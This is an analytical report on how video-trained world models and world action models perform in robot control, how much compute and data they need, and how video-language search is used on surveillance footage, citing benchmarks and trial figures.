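The longest plans in Minecraft so far have come from language models. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that were told to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided up the work themselves and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They acted by writing short programs, 2,783 in all, and reading the text that came back. To find an underground stronghold, one agent threw two objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed, which was 43 metres from the right room.

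The comparison with Dreamer 4 is unfair because the Gemini agents had much more help. The software gave them an exact list of nearby blocks and creatures, even those behind solid rock, and planned their walking routes. They also had extensive knowledge of Minecraft from training and played on Easy difficulty. Dreamer 4 had to work from the pixels on the screen. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, but also cite a separate project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent beat the dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 ready-made tools. Their result still shows that an agent can carry out a day-long plan without a video world model if other software handles perception and movement.

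The agents also died 605 times. Minecraft lets players return after dying, so even after a fatal mistake they lose only time and equipment. Long plans are much harder when a mistake can end the attempt for good. If each of the 24,000 actions needed to find a diamond had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing that, only about 9% of attempts would succeed. A robot or a car can't count on recovering from its mistakes, so success at long games is weak evidence that either could carry out an equally long plan safely.

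Memory is another obstacle. The Gemini agents kept written notes of places, dangers and lessons for the whole run, but Dreamer 4's world model retains no information about what happened ten seconds ago. A video-trained model might therefore be more useful for predicting the next few seconds, while a language model plans the next few hours. SIMA 2's team tried a similar division of labour. Gemini Pro watched the recent video and gave instructions, SIMA 2 carried them out, and together they built a campfire from a diagram.

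If long physical tasks become possible this way, the language model may contribute most of the planning ability and the video-trained model most of the physical skill. To measure how much the video-trained model adds to the risk, researchers would have to run the same planner with and without it on long tasks, working from camera images. The closest existing comparison involves software tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* found that simulating actions in advance barely helped agents that already had a tutorial. A robot will often have to act without one, and even good instructions won't specify how slippery a particular floor is. Trials on real machines are needed to find out whether a world model helps more in those conditions.

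## Robots trained from video

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding 7,831 hours of first-person human video to a robot controller's training raised its success rate on four manual tasks from 50.0% to 52.5%. Also training the controller on arm and finger movements that software extracted from the same footage raised the rate to 65.0%. Few experiments test so directly what a robot gains from video of people. The results suggest that most of the gain depends on extracting the movements from the footage.

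### How V-JEPA 2 chooses a movement

Meta's V-JEPA 2 was an earlier attempt to control a robot with a model that had learned mostly from video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, a network with about a billion parameters learned from over a million hours of internet video, most of it from YouTube, by predicting vectors for hidden parts of each clip. Meta then froze this network and trained a second, smaller one on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely.

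The second network receives the vector for the current frame, the arm's position and the arm's next movement, and predicts the vector for the frame a quarter of a second later. Seven numbers describe each movement: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no labels for which task the arm was attempting or whether it succeeded.

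To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. The first network converts the current camera image and the goal picture into vectors.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate movements at random, each limited to about 13 centimetres.
3. The second network predicts the vector that would follow each movement. The planner scores the movement by that vector's distance from the goal's, as LeWorldModel's planner does.
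4. The planner draws new candidates close to the best ones and scores them, for ten rounds in all.
5. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the camera takes a new picture.

The method can also score sequences of several movements and carry out only the first movement before replanning. In the published trials, however, it planned just one movement ahead, so people had to divide longer tasks into parts. For picking up and placing an object, they supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The robot had 18 movements to match them. Each movement took 16 seconds to compute, so moving one object took nearly five minutes.

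Meta tested the system in two laboratories that don't appear in the robot recordings, running each task ten times in each laboratory. It compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a controller that had learned to imitate more than a million robot recordings and was then trained further on the full collection from which Meta took its 62 hours.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
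| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at grasping and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though a robot has to grasp an object before it can place it. The extra goal pictures may have helped, or 20 trials per task may be too few to give stable percentages.

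The trials show that a model trained mostly on other people's videos can guide a real arm in an unfamiliar room. They don't show how much the million hours of video contributed, because Octo also differs from V-JEPA 2 in its design, robot data and way of choosing actions. Meta also tried planning with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos that had learned from 20 million hours of footage. The arm reached the target position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. Generating video was so slow that the planner took four minutes per movement, even when it considered only 80 candidates per round. The comparison is therefore better evidence about speed than about which model predicts more accurately.

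The planner also depended on the camera's position, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move. The team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5. Replanning corrects that kind of error when the arm is reaching through empty space, but it can't undo a spill if the error causes one.

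### Controllers that generate the future

A world action model generates a short video of the coming scene together with the robot movements that would produce it, without searching through candidate movements. The robot then carries out the generated movements.

Most recent robot controllers start instead from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures paired with text, and developers train it on robot recordings to output movements. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, explain the weakness of this approach with two examples. Such a controller can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it can recognise both and has learned the movement from robot data. It can't untie a shoelace if the robot data never showed that skill. A world action model starts from a video generation model, which has seen a great many hands and objects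 in motion. Its task divides into two parts:

P(video, movements | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(movements | video, past)

The video model has already learned much of the first part from the internet. It needs robot recordings mainly to learn the second part, which is how to infer the movement from the change in the picture.

Ye and colleagues at Nvidia built a world action model called DreamZero from Wan 2.1, an openly available video generation model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. DreamZero predicts 1.6 seconds at a time. After each prediction, real camera images replace the generated ones in its memory, so mistakes in the video don't accumulate.

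The team trained two vision-language controllers, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on the same recordings. In new places with new objects, DreamZero averaged 62.2% on ten familiar tasks, compared with 27.4% for the better of the two. On ten tasks missing from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%. The vision-language controllers had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of other robot recordings, and versions without that training scored close to zero.

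These figures come from the developer and measure task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Completion rates were much lower. On a second robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on 20 unfamiliar tasks but completed nine of 40 attempts. The vision-language controllers completed three and five attempts.

Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, an overview of world action models, cites a public comparison that supports the same conclusion. The comparison, RoboArena, tests controllers on open-ended tasks with real robots. In April 2026, DreamZero had a rating of 1750 and π0.5 had 1622. If the ratings work like chess ratings, DreamZero would win about 68% of direct comparisons.

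DreamZero's lead over its rivals doesn't show how much video pretraining helps, because DreamZero, unlike them, is also trained to predict video while it learns from robot recordings. The overview presents the benefits of video pretraining as hypotheses, and the field still lacks clean comparisons between models that differ only in that pretraining.

DreamZero learned to control robots from video reduced to five frames a second, and V-JEPA 2 from video reduced to four. At those rates, a glass falling from a table would appear in only about two frames. A robot that has to catch the glass, or avoid a person who stumbles, may need the frames in between.

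Developers are also trying other designs. Nvidia says its Cosmos Policy turns movements into artificial video frames, which the model generates in the same way as pictures. Averaging the values in such a frame recovers the motor command. Cosmos 3, a newer video model from the same family, could be the starting point for a controller, but its Physics-IQ scores measure its videos, not a robot's performance. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but doesn't generate video when it acts. In simulation, it nearly matched a similar controller that does generate video, and it ran several times faster.

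### What video adds when the rest stays the same

Ma and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of video from that of robot data. They trained four versions of a world action model with the same robot recordings, simulation data and training budget, and changed only what each version learned from human footage. Every version then trained on the same demonstrations of the test tasks, which were tidying a table, dealing cards, preparing fruit juice and picking up eggs. A real robot with human-like hands attempted each task 20 times.

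| Human data added | Average progress | Success rate | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 50.0% | 40 |
| Video | 70.5% | 52.5% | 42 |
| Video and arm movements | 76.8% | 56.3% | 45 |
| Video, arm and finger movements | 87.5% | 65.0% | 52 |

Two extra successes could easily be luck. Even the full version's 12 extra successes would occur by chance about one time in 20, but progress and success both rose at every step, which makes the result more convincing. In a separate experiment, both also rose each time the team added labelled footage, from none to 7,831 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

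All four versions started from Wan 2.2, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary video. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more footage to a video-trained model. It can't show how a controller would perform with no video training.

The movement labels came largely from the video itself. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The footage therefore contained useful information about actions, but training the model to predict the next frames did little to turn that information into control. This is a practical version of the problem that latent-action models try to solve. Estimating hand positions works best when a head-mounted camera has a clear view of both hands, which much internet video doesn't offer.

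*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller on more human footage, up to 20,854 hours, also using estimated hand movements. The controller starts from a vision-language model and never predicts video. Average progress on five difficult tasks, including sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of footage to 0.71 with 20,000. A version trained on wrist movements alone did poorly, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' results.

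The error in predicting people's hand movements fell along a smooth curve:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

*EgoScale* defines D as the number of hours of data, but its formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The formula would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before that point.

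*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, also questions how far the trend extends and how much it depends on a robot hand that moves almost like a human one. Zheng and colleagues partly answer the second question. They found that human data also raised success by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks for a robot with three-fingered hands, after some training on recordings of that robot.

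Generalist AI has collected far more data of this kind. According to Nvidia's overview, it trained its GEN-1 model on 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices. These recordings of people handling things were made for training, so success with them wouldn't show that a robot can learn as much from YouTube.

*Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), from the video generation company Runway, gives more direct evidence that ordinary video is useful for training robots. It announces a world action model and compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on robot video. Runway then trained both versions further on robot data. Robots using the version pretrained on web video placed objects an average of 16.1 centimetres from the target, compared with 16.0 centimetres for the version pretrained on robot video. Web video therefore seems to be as useful as robot video for pretraining. But an error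 of 16 centimetres is larger than the width of most cups, and Runway gives no success rates.

DreamZero also seemed to benefit from video without movement labels. Ye and colleagues trained it on 12 minutes of video of people performing nine tasks missing from its robot data, and its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or even zero. A real gain would be consistent with the tiny effect Ma and colleagues got from 7,831 hours of video, because DreamZero's footage showed exactly the tasks in the test and its robot had simple two-sided grippers. Knowing roughly where the hand should go leaves much more of the movement unspecified when the hand has 20 joints.

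### Whether better physics makes a better robot

Ye and colleagues argue that better video models will produce better robots. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. On easy pick-and-place tasks, a version built on a 5-billion-parameter video model averaged 21% progress, compared with 50% for the version built on a 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's videos more often showed things that weren't in the real scene. However, the comparison covers only two models, and a larger model may be better at following instructions or recognising objects as well as at physics.

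In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined the physics of video models like those inside world action models. They took 499 pairs of possible and impossible videos from IntPhys 2, blended each pair at the point where the two differed, and added noise. A video generation model then restored a clear picture, while the procedure steered it towards whichever original its output was closer to. At the highest noise level, three human judges classed 47% to 52% of the results as impossible. The figure was 48.0% for a small version of Wan 2.1 and 50.5% for Cosmos-Predict2, the model behind Cosmos Policy.

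The models showed little preference for the physically possible ending. But the test used only two endings and no written instructions, so it doesn't measure how often these models break physical laws in normal use. Yoo and colleagues ran no robot trials, so their results can't show whether the accuracy of a model's physics predicts a robot's success.

V-JEPA 2's results suggest that the link between a video model's physical accuracy and a robot's performance may be weak for short tasks. The model did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, yet a robot using it moved cups successfully in 80% of trials. A planner that gets a new picture after every movement doesn't need to predict whether a hidden object still exists. Physical accuracy may matter more when the robot can't see or correct a mistake in time, such as when it lifts something heavier than it looks. Researchers could test this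 by building the same controller on several video models of similar size, scoring each model on physics and comparing the robots on the same tasks.

A model also wouldn't learn how its own robot works from general physics alone. Nvidia's overview describes giving Google's Veo 3.1 a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asking for a video of the arm pushing down the lever. The movement looked smooth, but the lever didn't go all the way down and the robot's gripper turned into a four-fingered hand.

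### How far these trials are from unsupervised work

A 65% success rate is good for research on robot hands but far too low for a robot working alone. As in Minecraft, the risk of failure builds up over a long job. A robot would need a 99.9% success rate on each task to have a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

Trials of this size are too small to confirm such reliability. Ma and colleagues' robot tidied the table in all 20 attempts at normal speed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Success rates are also a poor measure of danger because they count all failures equally, whether the robot misses an egg or knocks a pan of hot oil onto someone.

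Ma and colleagues also trained their controller to work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. At its highest setting, it tidied the table in 40 seconds instead of 82 and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. The faster setting would appeal to businesses, but an arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy when it hits something.

World action models seem to cope better than vision-language controllers when their surroundings change. On Bench2Dex, a set of simulated two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues' controller succeeded in 55.4% of trials in familiar scenes and 50.5% when both the layout and the appearance changed. The best version of Nvidia's GR00T fell from 44.2% to 29.2%. Performance is still low on harder tests. On HandsOn, another simulated benchmark, the same controller from Ma and colleagues averaged 30.6% across 50 tasks, the highest score in their comparison.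 OpenAI's GPT-6, which controlled the robot by issuing movement commands, scored 5.2%, so a strong language model isn't yet a substitute for physical training.

Greater flexibility makes robots harder to test. DreamZero will attempt almost any task a user types, including ones its developers never tried. A robot that can't do a task may also do something else instead of stopping. In Ye and colleagues' trials, the vision-language controllers often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

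Teaching a robot a new task or moving a controller to a new machine now takes little robot data. Zheng and colleagues trained a robot on human footage and a small set of matched human and robot recordings. It then learned to fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It learned to unscrew bottles in the same way, with 55% success. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a different robot with 30 minutes of recordings, and the model could still follow instructions involving objects that weren't in those recordings. Needing less robot data helps small companies and laboratories, but it would also help someone who wanted a robot to do something its developer had ruled out, especially if that person had a copy of the model.

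Anyone can download DreamZero's weights, and Runway plans to release those of Praxis-1 after testing it with partner companies. Once weights are public, a developer can't recall them or make users keep its safeguards. Releasing these models adds less risk than it otherwise would, because a version of π0.5 was already public and could be retrained in the same way. Hardware also limits who can use the new models. DreamZero needs two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips to update its plan seven times a second, while vision-language controllers can run faster on consumer graphics cards.

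DreamZero has other limits that matter for long unsupervised jobs. It retains less than seven seconds of video, so a longer job would need a separate planner. It also struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as putting a key in a lock.

World action models offer one possible safeguard. Because DreamZero's movements closely follow its generated video, a person or a monitoring program could in principle check the video for a collision before the robot moves. Efforts to make the robot faster undermine this safeguard. The fastest version of DreamZero leaves its video partly unfinished, and Fast-WAM and Ma and colleagues' controller generate no video while the robot is working. A developer who wants to check the video first will probably have to accept a slower robot.

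## How much compute and data dense video training needs

The video models behind these robot controllers took far less compute to train than the largest language models. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute). Grok-3, a language model xAI had trained more than a year earlier, took roughly a hundred times as much. Nvidia started with three billion videos for Cosmos 3 but had only about 5,400 hours of robot recordings, so developers may run short of data about actions before they run short of computing power.

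### A worked estimate

One million hours of video is 3.6 billion seconds. Before training, software divides the video into tokens, each representing a small block of the picture. If a developer keeps four frames a second and turns each frame into 256 tokens, the total is:

3.6 billion seconds × 4 frames × 256 tokens ≈ 3.7 trillion tokens

At 24 frames a second, it is about 22 trillion.

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also uses:

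training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters that sees each token once therefore needs about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP at four frames a second and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 24 frames a second. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that each GB200 processor (GPU) sustained 520 trillion operations a second while training the smaller of its two released models. At that speed, 1,024 GPUs would finish training in about five days at four frames a second and four weeks at 24.

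### Why real costs differ

Compression greatly affects the number of tokens. Cosmos 3's compressor merges every four frames, then turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels into one token. A second of video at 24 frames a second takes about 5,400 tokens at 720p (1280 by 720 pixels), but only 360 at 320 by 192. A million hours is therefore about 19 trillion tokens at the higher resolution and 1.3 trillion at the lower one.

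The rule of thumb also leaves out attention, in which the network compares the tokens in a clip with one another. Doubling the length of a clip quadruples the number of comparisons. Based on the published dimensions of the smaller Cosmos 3 model, attention adds only about a fifth to the compute needed for the longest low-resolution clips. For the longest 720p clips, which have 300 frames, attention alone takes about 2.5 times the rule's estimate of total compute.

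Extra cameras lengthen the sequence further. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a driving model that trains on seven camera views at once, plus laser scans and control signals. One training example with 397 frames per camera, about 13 seconds at 30 frames a second, contains 1.53 million tokens. The developers have to spread each example over 32 GPUs.

Masking reduces the compute needed for training. V-JEPA 2's main network processes only the visible parts of a clip, although a second copy has to process the whole clip to supply the targets. Assran and colleagues saved much more compute by training mostly on short, low-resolution clips and using longer, higher-resolution ones only for the last 12,000 of 252,000 steps. This cut training from roughly 60 GPU-years to about seven.

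Diffusion training, in which a model learns to remove noise, adds to the compute needed in other ways. Each pass over a clip uses one randomly chosen amount of noise, so it trains the model on only part of its task. Further passes teach the model more, but under the rule, five passes take five times as much compute as one. Running the compressor also takes time. In the smaller Cosmos 3 models, it initially took up most of the forward pass, the part of each training step in which the model makes its prediction.

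Developers also repeat some footage far more than the rest. V-JEPA 2's collection included 1.6 million hours from YouTube before filtering and 614 hours from Kinetics, a set of short clips of human actions, yet each supplied about 19% of the training samples. Another quarter of the samples were still photographs, each repeated to make a 16-frame clip. "Over a million hours" is therefore the size of the collection Meta drew on, not the amount of video used in training.

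FLOP counts don't include the time GPUs spend waiting. Nvidia's GPUs reached only 23% to 30% of their theoretical speed when training Cosmos 3. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), which describes software for training such models, reports that preparing data took up 45% of each Cosmos 3 training step. Moving that work from CPUs to GPUs reduced the share to 5%. If the other work took as long as before, each step became about 40% shorter.

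Storage adds another cost. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He, who worked on Cosmos at Nvidia and then led work on xAI's Grok Imagine, gives the example of a billion five-megabyte videos, which fill five petabytes. Their compressed versions take up about as much again. At Amazon's prices, which the interviewers looked up, five petabytes cost about $100,000 a month to store and $230,000 to download once.

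### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough to calculate their training compute directly:

| Model | Developer's figures | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion parameters; over 1 million hours; about 7 GPU-years on Nvidia A100s | 2–3 × 10^22 |
| Cosmos, first version | 20 million hours of raw video; about 100 million clips after filtering | No estimate |
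| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 2 billion and 14 billion parameters; 35 million hours of raw video; 200 million clips after filtering | No estimate |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 8 billion parameters in the part that generates video; 31 trillion tokens | 1.5–2.8 × 10^24 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 32 billion parameters in the part that generates video; 18 trillion tokens | 3.4–5.7 × 10^24 |
| Meta Movie Gen | Compute slightly under 10^25 FLOP | Not needed |
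| Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 | Too little for a direct calculation | Probably above 10^25 |
| Kling and Seedance | Too little for a direct calculation | Probably below 10^25 |

The V-JEPA 2 estimate assumes that its GPUs ran at 30% to 40% of their top speed. For Cosmos 3, the lower figures come from the rule of thumb and the higher ones from Nvidia's measurements of compute per token, which include attention. Both sets of figures cover only the main stage of training on images, video and sound, and leave out the training of Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model that Nvidia started from.

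The last three rows come from Epoch AI's list of large models, which dates from about mid-2025. Epoch AI calls its Sora and Veo estimates speculative. It inferred that both models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that also matters in EU law, because their videos looked better than Movie Gen's and because OpenAI and Google had more computing power than Meta. But quality is a weak guide to compute, since developers can also improve a model by choosing better data or methods. Cosmos 3 Super, which probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, scored 80.0 for generating video from text in Nvidia's own tests, compared with 79.1 for Veo 3.1.

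The same list puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest language model at the end of 2026 would take around 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly a thousand times as much as Cosmos 3 Super.

He compares the compute needed to train a large video model to that needed for a medium-sized language model. His figures, about 20 billion active parameters and tens of trillions of tokens, give a few times 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the estimates for Cosmos 3.

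The raw hours in the table greatly overstate how much video the models trained on. Nvidia's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how software cut 35 million hours of footage into more than six billion clips, then removed near-duplicates and clips with little useful motion, too much on-screen text or poor picture quality. It also removed cartoons and video games, which don't follow real physics. About 4% of the clips remained. These 200 million clips each lasted between 5 and 60 seconds, so they total between 0.3 million and 3.3 million hours.

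### How much video is left

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion seconds of video and a similar number of images. It guessed that an image or a second of video is equivalent to 22 text tokens, with a plausible range of 2 to 290. At that rate, images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion available as text. Public audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion.

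Epoch AI says that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training, but these central figures only about double it. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, so tripling the data supports a training run about nine times as large, while doubling it supports one about four times as large. Epoch AI's range for all the data available by 2030 is very wide, from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

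Nvidia's later experience suggests that video may contribute less than Epoch AI's median estimate. That estimate assumes that low quality reduces the value of the data to a fifth, and that training on it five times makes up for the loss. If only 4% of video is usable, five passes would recover only a fifth of the original total. But Nvidia kept 30% of clips for the first version of Cosmos, so the usable share depends partly on how strictly the developer filters.

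Video also seems to be an inefficient substitute for text. Cosmos 3 processes about 5,400 tokens for each second of 720p video, and Epoch AI's central guess is that these are equivalent to 22 tokens of text. A developer who only wanted to improve a model's language skills would therefore have little reason to train on video. Epoch AI also cautions that there has been too little research to conclude that training on one kind of data improves performance on another. The case for dense video is stronger if models can learn physical skills from it that they can't learn from text.

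### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. Developers of language models use such formulas to predict a large model's performance from the results of small ones. He says he learned from Cosmos that video models follow a similar law, and that he moved to a company with more computing power for this reason. His account is informed, but he gives no formula in the interview that others could test.

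V-JEPA 2 offers published measurements instead. Assran and colleagues started with a smaller model that averaged 84.2% on six tests of recognising actions and objects, then made four changes in turn:

| Change | Gain in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From 2 million to 22 million training samples | 1.0 point |
| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 points |
| From 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 points |
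| Sharper pictures and longer clips | 0.7 points |

Every change helped, but using eleven times as much data raised accuracy by only one point. The gain was larger on tests that depend on appearance than on those that depend on motion. In a separate comparison, filtering the YouTube footage raised accuracy by 1.4 points, so choosing better clips can improve accuracy more than adding clips. Lengthening the clips from 16 to 64 frames also helped, but going to 128 or 256 frames did not improve results further on these tests.

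Better recognition doesn't guarantee a better understanding of physics. The models that Su and colleagues compared on IntPhys 2 all scored close to chance, although the largest training set held about 13,500 times as much footage as the smallest. The models also differed in size and in the type of footage they were trained on, so this comparison can't establish a scaling law.

The best evidence of a scaling law for robots comes from EgoScale, which improved steadily with more footage of people's hands, but that footage had movement labels. Nobody has shown that lower error at predicting unlabelled video predictably makes robots more successful. A developer could therefore forecast the quality of a model's videos fairly well without knowing whether a robot using the model will succeed at a task.

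Scaling laws for text also suggest that developers could build much larger video models from the footage they already have. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Cosmos 3 Nano trained on nearly 3,900. At 20 tokens per parameter, its 31 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, not far below the compute used for Grok-3. But neighbouring video tokens repeat much of the same information, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is probably higher for video, and the best model smaller. Robots also need models small enough to respond quickly.

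A bigger video model may not be the most promising investment. Latent Space summarises He as believing that video models get their intelligence mainly from language models rather than from video. He has since left xAI to work on language models. Cosmos 3 is consistent with his view, since its reasoning and video-generating parts both began as copies of a vision-language model. It doesn't prove him right, because Nvidia would need to compare it with an equally large model trained from scratch to measure what that starting point contributed.

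### Why recordings of actions are scarcer

Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) explains that data for training robots is hard to collect because the recordings must alternate between what the robot sees and what it does, and because the robot's actions can damage the robot or its surroundings. The danger is greatest early in training, when the robot most needs to explore.

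For Cosmos 3, Nvidia assembled 61,300 hours of video with actions attached:

| Source | Hours | What counts as the action |
|---|---|---|
| People wearing head-mounted cameras | 41,300 | Movements of the head and wrists; positions of the fingertips |
| Cars | 10,000 | The car's movement |
| Robots | 5,400 | Movements of the arms; opening of the gripper |
| Moving cameras in ordinary video | 4,600 | The camera's movement, estimated from the picture |

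AgiBot alone supplied 4,370 of the 5,400 hours of robot recordings, which also limits their variety. At 720p, all the robot footage would come to about 0.1 trillion tokens, or 0.3% of what Cosmos 3 Nano processed in its main training stage. Nvidia had enough compute to process far more robot data than it had.

Other collections are similar in size. Open X-Embodiment, which many laboratories use, contains over a million recorded robot movements. DROID, the source of V-JEPA 2's robot data, contains 350 hours of recordings divided into 76,000 movements, or about 17 seconds each. If the movements in Open X-Embodiment are about as long, it holds fewer than 5,000 hours. Generalist AI has 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices, about 100 times that estimate, but they record people rather than robots.

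Even the robot recordings leave out part of the action. To put data from different robots in a common format, Nvidia calculated each arm movement from the arm's change in position instead of using the commands sent to its motors. If a robot pulls hard on a stuck drawer and the arm doesn't move, the recording shows no movement, so a model can't learn from it how hard the robot pulled.

Money could relieve much of this shortage. If 500 people each controlled a robot for 2,000 hours a year, they could record a million hours in one year. At $30 an hour, their wages would total $30 million, and the robots and repairs would cost extra. Companies with many machines already at work, including China's manufacturers, could collect some of the data more cheaply.

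A million hours may also be more than anyone needs. V-JEPA 2 learned to control an arm from 62 hours of recordings, and Nvidia turned Cosmos 3 Nano into a robot controller with the 350-hour DROID collection. But both used one type of arm for tabletop tasks. A robot that has to work safely in many homes will encounter more kinds of objects, people and accidents, and a small collection is unlikely to include the rare ones.

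### Who can train these models

A university can afford to train a model on the scale of V-JEPA 2. Training one takes seven GPU-years, or about six weeks on 64 A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The main obstacle may be obtaining and storing a million hours of video rather than processing it.

Cosmos 3 required a larger budget. At the speeds Nvidia reports, the main training stage would take about 61 days on 1,024 GB200s for Nano and 48 days on 2,048 for Super. If a GPU costs $5 an hour to rent, that stage would cost about $7 million for Nano and $12 million for Super. Failed experiments, staff and data would add to the cost, but a well-funded start-up could afford it. Experience also speeds up development. He says that a few engineers at xAI built the first version of Grok Imagine in three months, starting with no video data, training software or model.

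Training a video model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 33,000 GB200s running for seven or eight weeks. Only a few companies and governments can provide that much hardware, but the leading language-model developers already have it and could start such a run now if they thought it worth delaying other work.

One pass through the internet's 10 trillion seconds of video at 720p would take a model the size of Cosmos 3 Super about 10^28 FLOP, not counting attention. On Epoch AI's growth trend, the largest training runs would reach that level in 2027. Access to footage would then matter more than computing power. Most of the internet's video is on YouTube, which Google owns. By Epoch AI's figures, YouTube holds some 14 billion videos averaging about ten minutes each, or nearly nine trillion seconds. Other developers would have to either get Google's permission to use this footage or collect it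 without permission and accept the legal risk.

Adapting a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one. Nvidia has released the weights of Cosmos 3 Nano and Cosmos 3 Super, so a small company can start with a model that took thousands of GPUs to train and spend its money on recordings of its robots. The robot controller that Nvidia made from Nano runs on two workstation graphics cards.

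## Surveillance and privacy

Surveillance software needs only footage of people, which cameras already produce in large amounts, whereas robot developers lack the recordings of actions they need. American police search some of this surveillance footage by typing descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Image-language models, which learn to match still pictures with captions, can handle most searches of this kind. Training on dense video helps mainly when motion matters, such as in telling whether someone is walking or running.

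### Searching footage with words

CLIP, a widely used image-language model, converts pictures and sentences into vectors. Its training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together. *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* (2026) describes how software uses CLIP to search video:

1. The software takes up to 12 frames from each clip, usually from one frame a second.
2. CLIP converts each frame into a vector, and the software averages the vectors.
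3. CLIP converts the typed query into a vector.
4. The software ranks the clips by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's.

The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the method can't distinguish a clip of a person entering a shop from the same clip played backwards. This limitation doesn't affect a search for an orange vest.

Commercial products also use models that combine images and language. In Nvidia's *How to Combine Vision-Language Models with Vector Search for Video*, a vision-language model describes selected frames, and a database stores the descriptions as vectors. Nvidia's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* adds ordinary object detection and tracking, so an operator can filter by vehicle type, colour and location at once.

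These searches are still unreliable on difficult questions. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,041 multiple-choice questions about surveillance videos averaging about six minutes. Some questions include a photo of a person and ask, for instance, when that person entered the building. The paper's system cuts the video into clips of individual people and converts the clips into vectors. It passes the three clips that best match the question to a multimodal model, which answers and gives a time.

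The system chose the right answer to 66.0% of the questions, but the time intervals it gave overlapped with the correct ones by only 13.6% on average. Overlap here is the time the two intervals share divided by the total time they cover. For a ten-second event, a ten-second interval that started about 7.6 seconds late would get this score. An investigator would therefore often have to watch the footage anyway.

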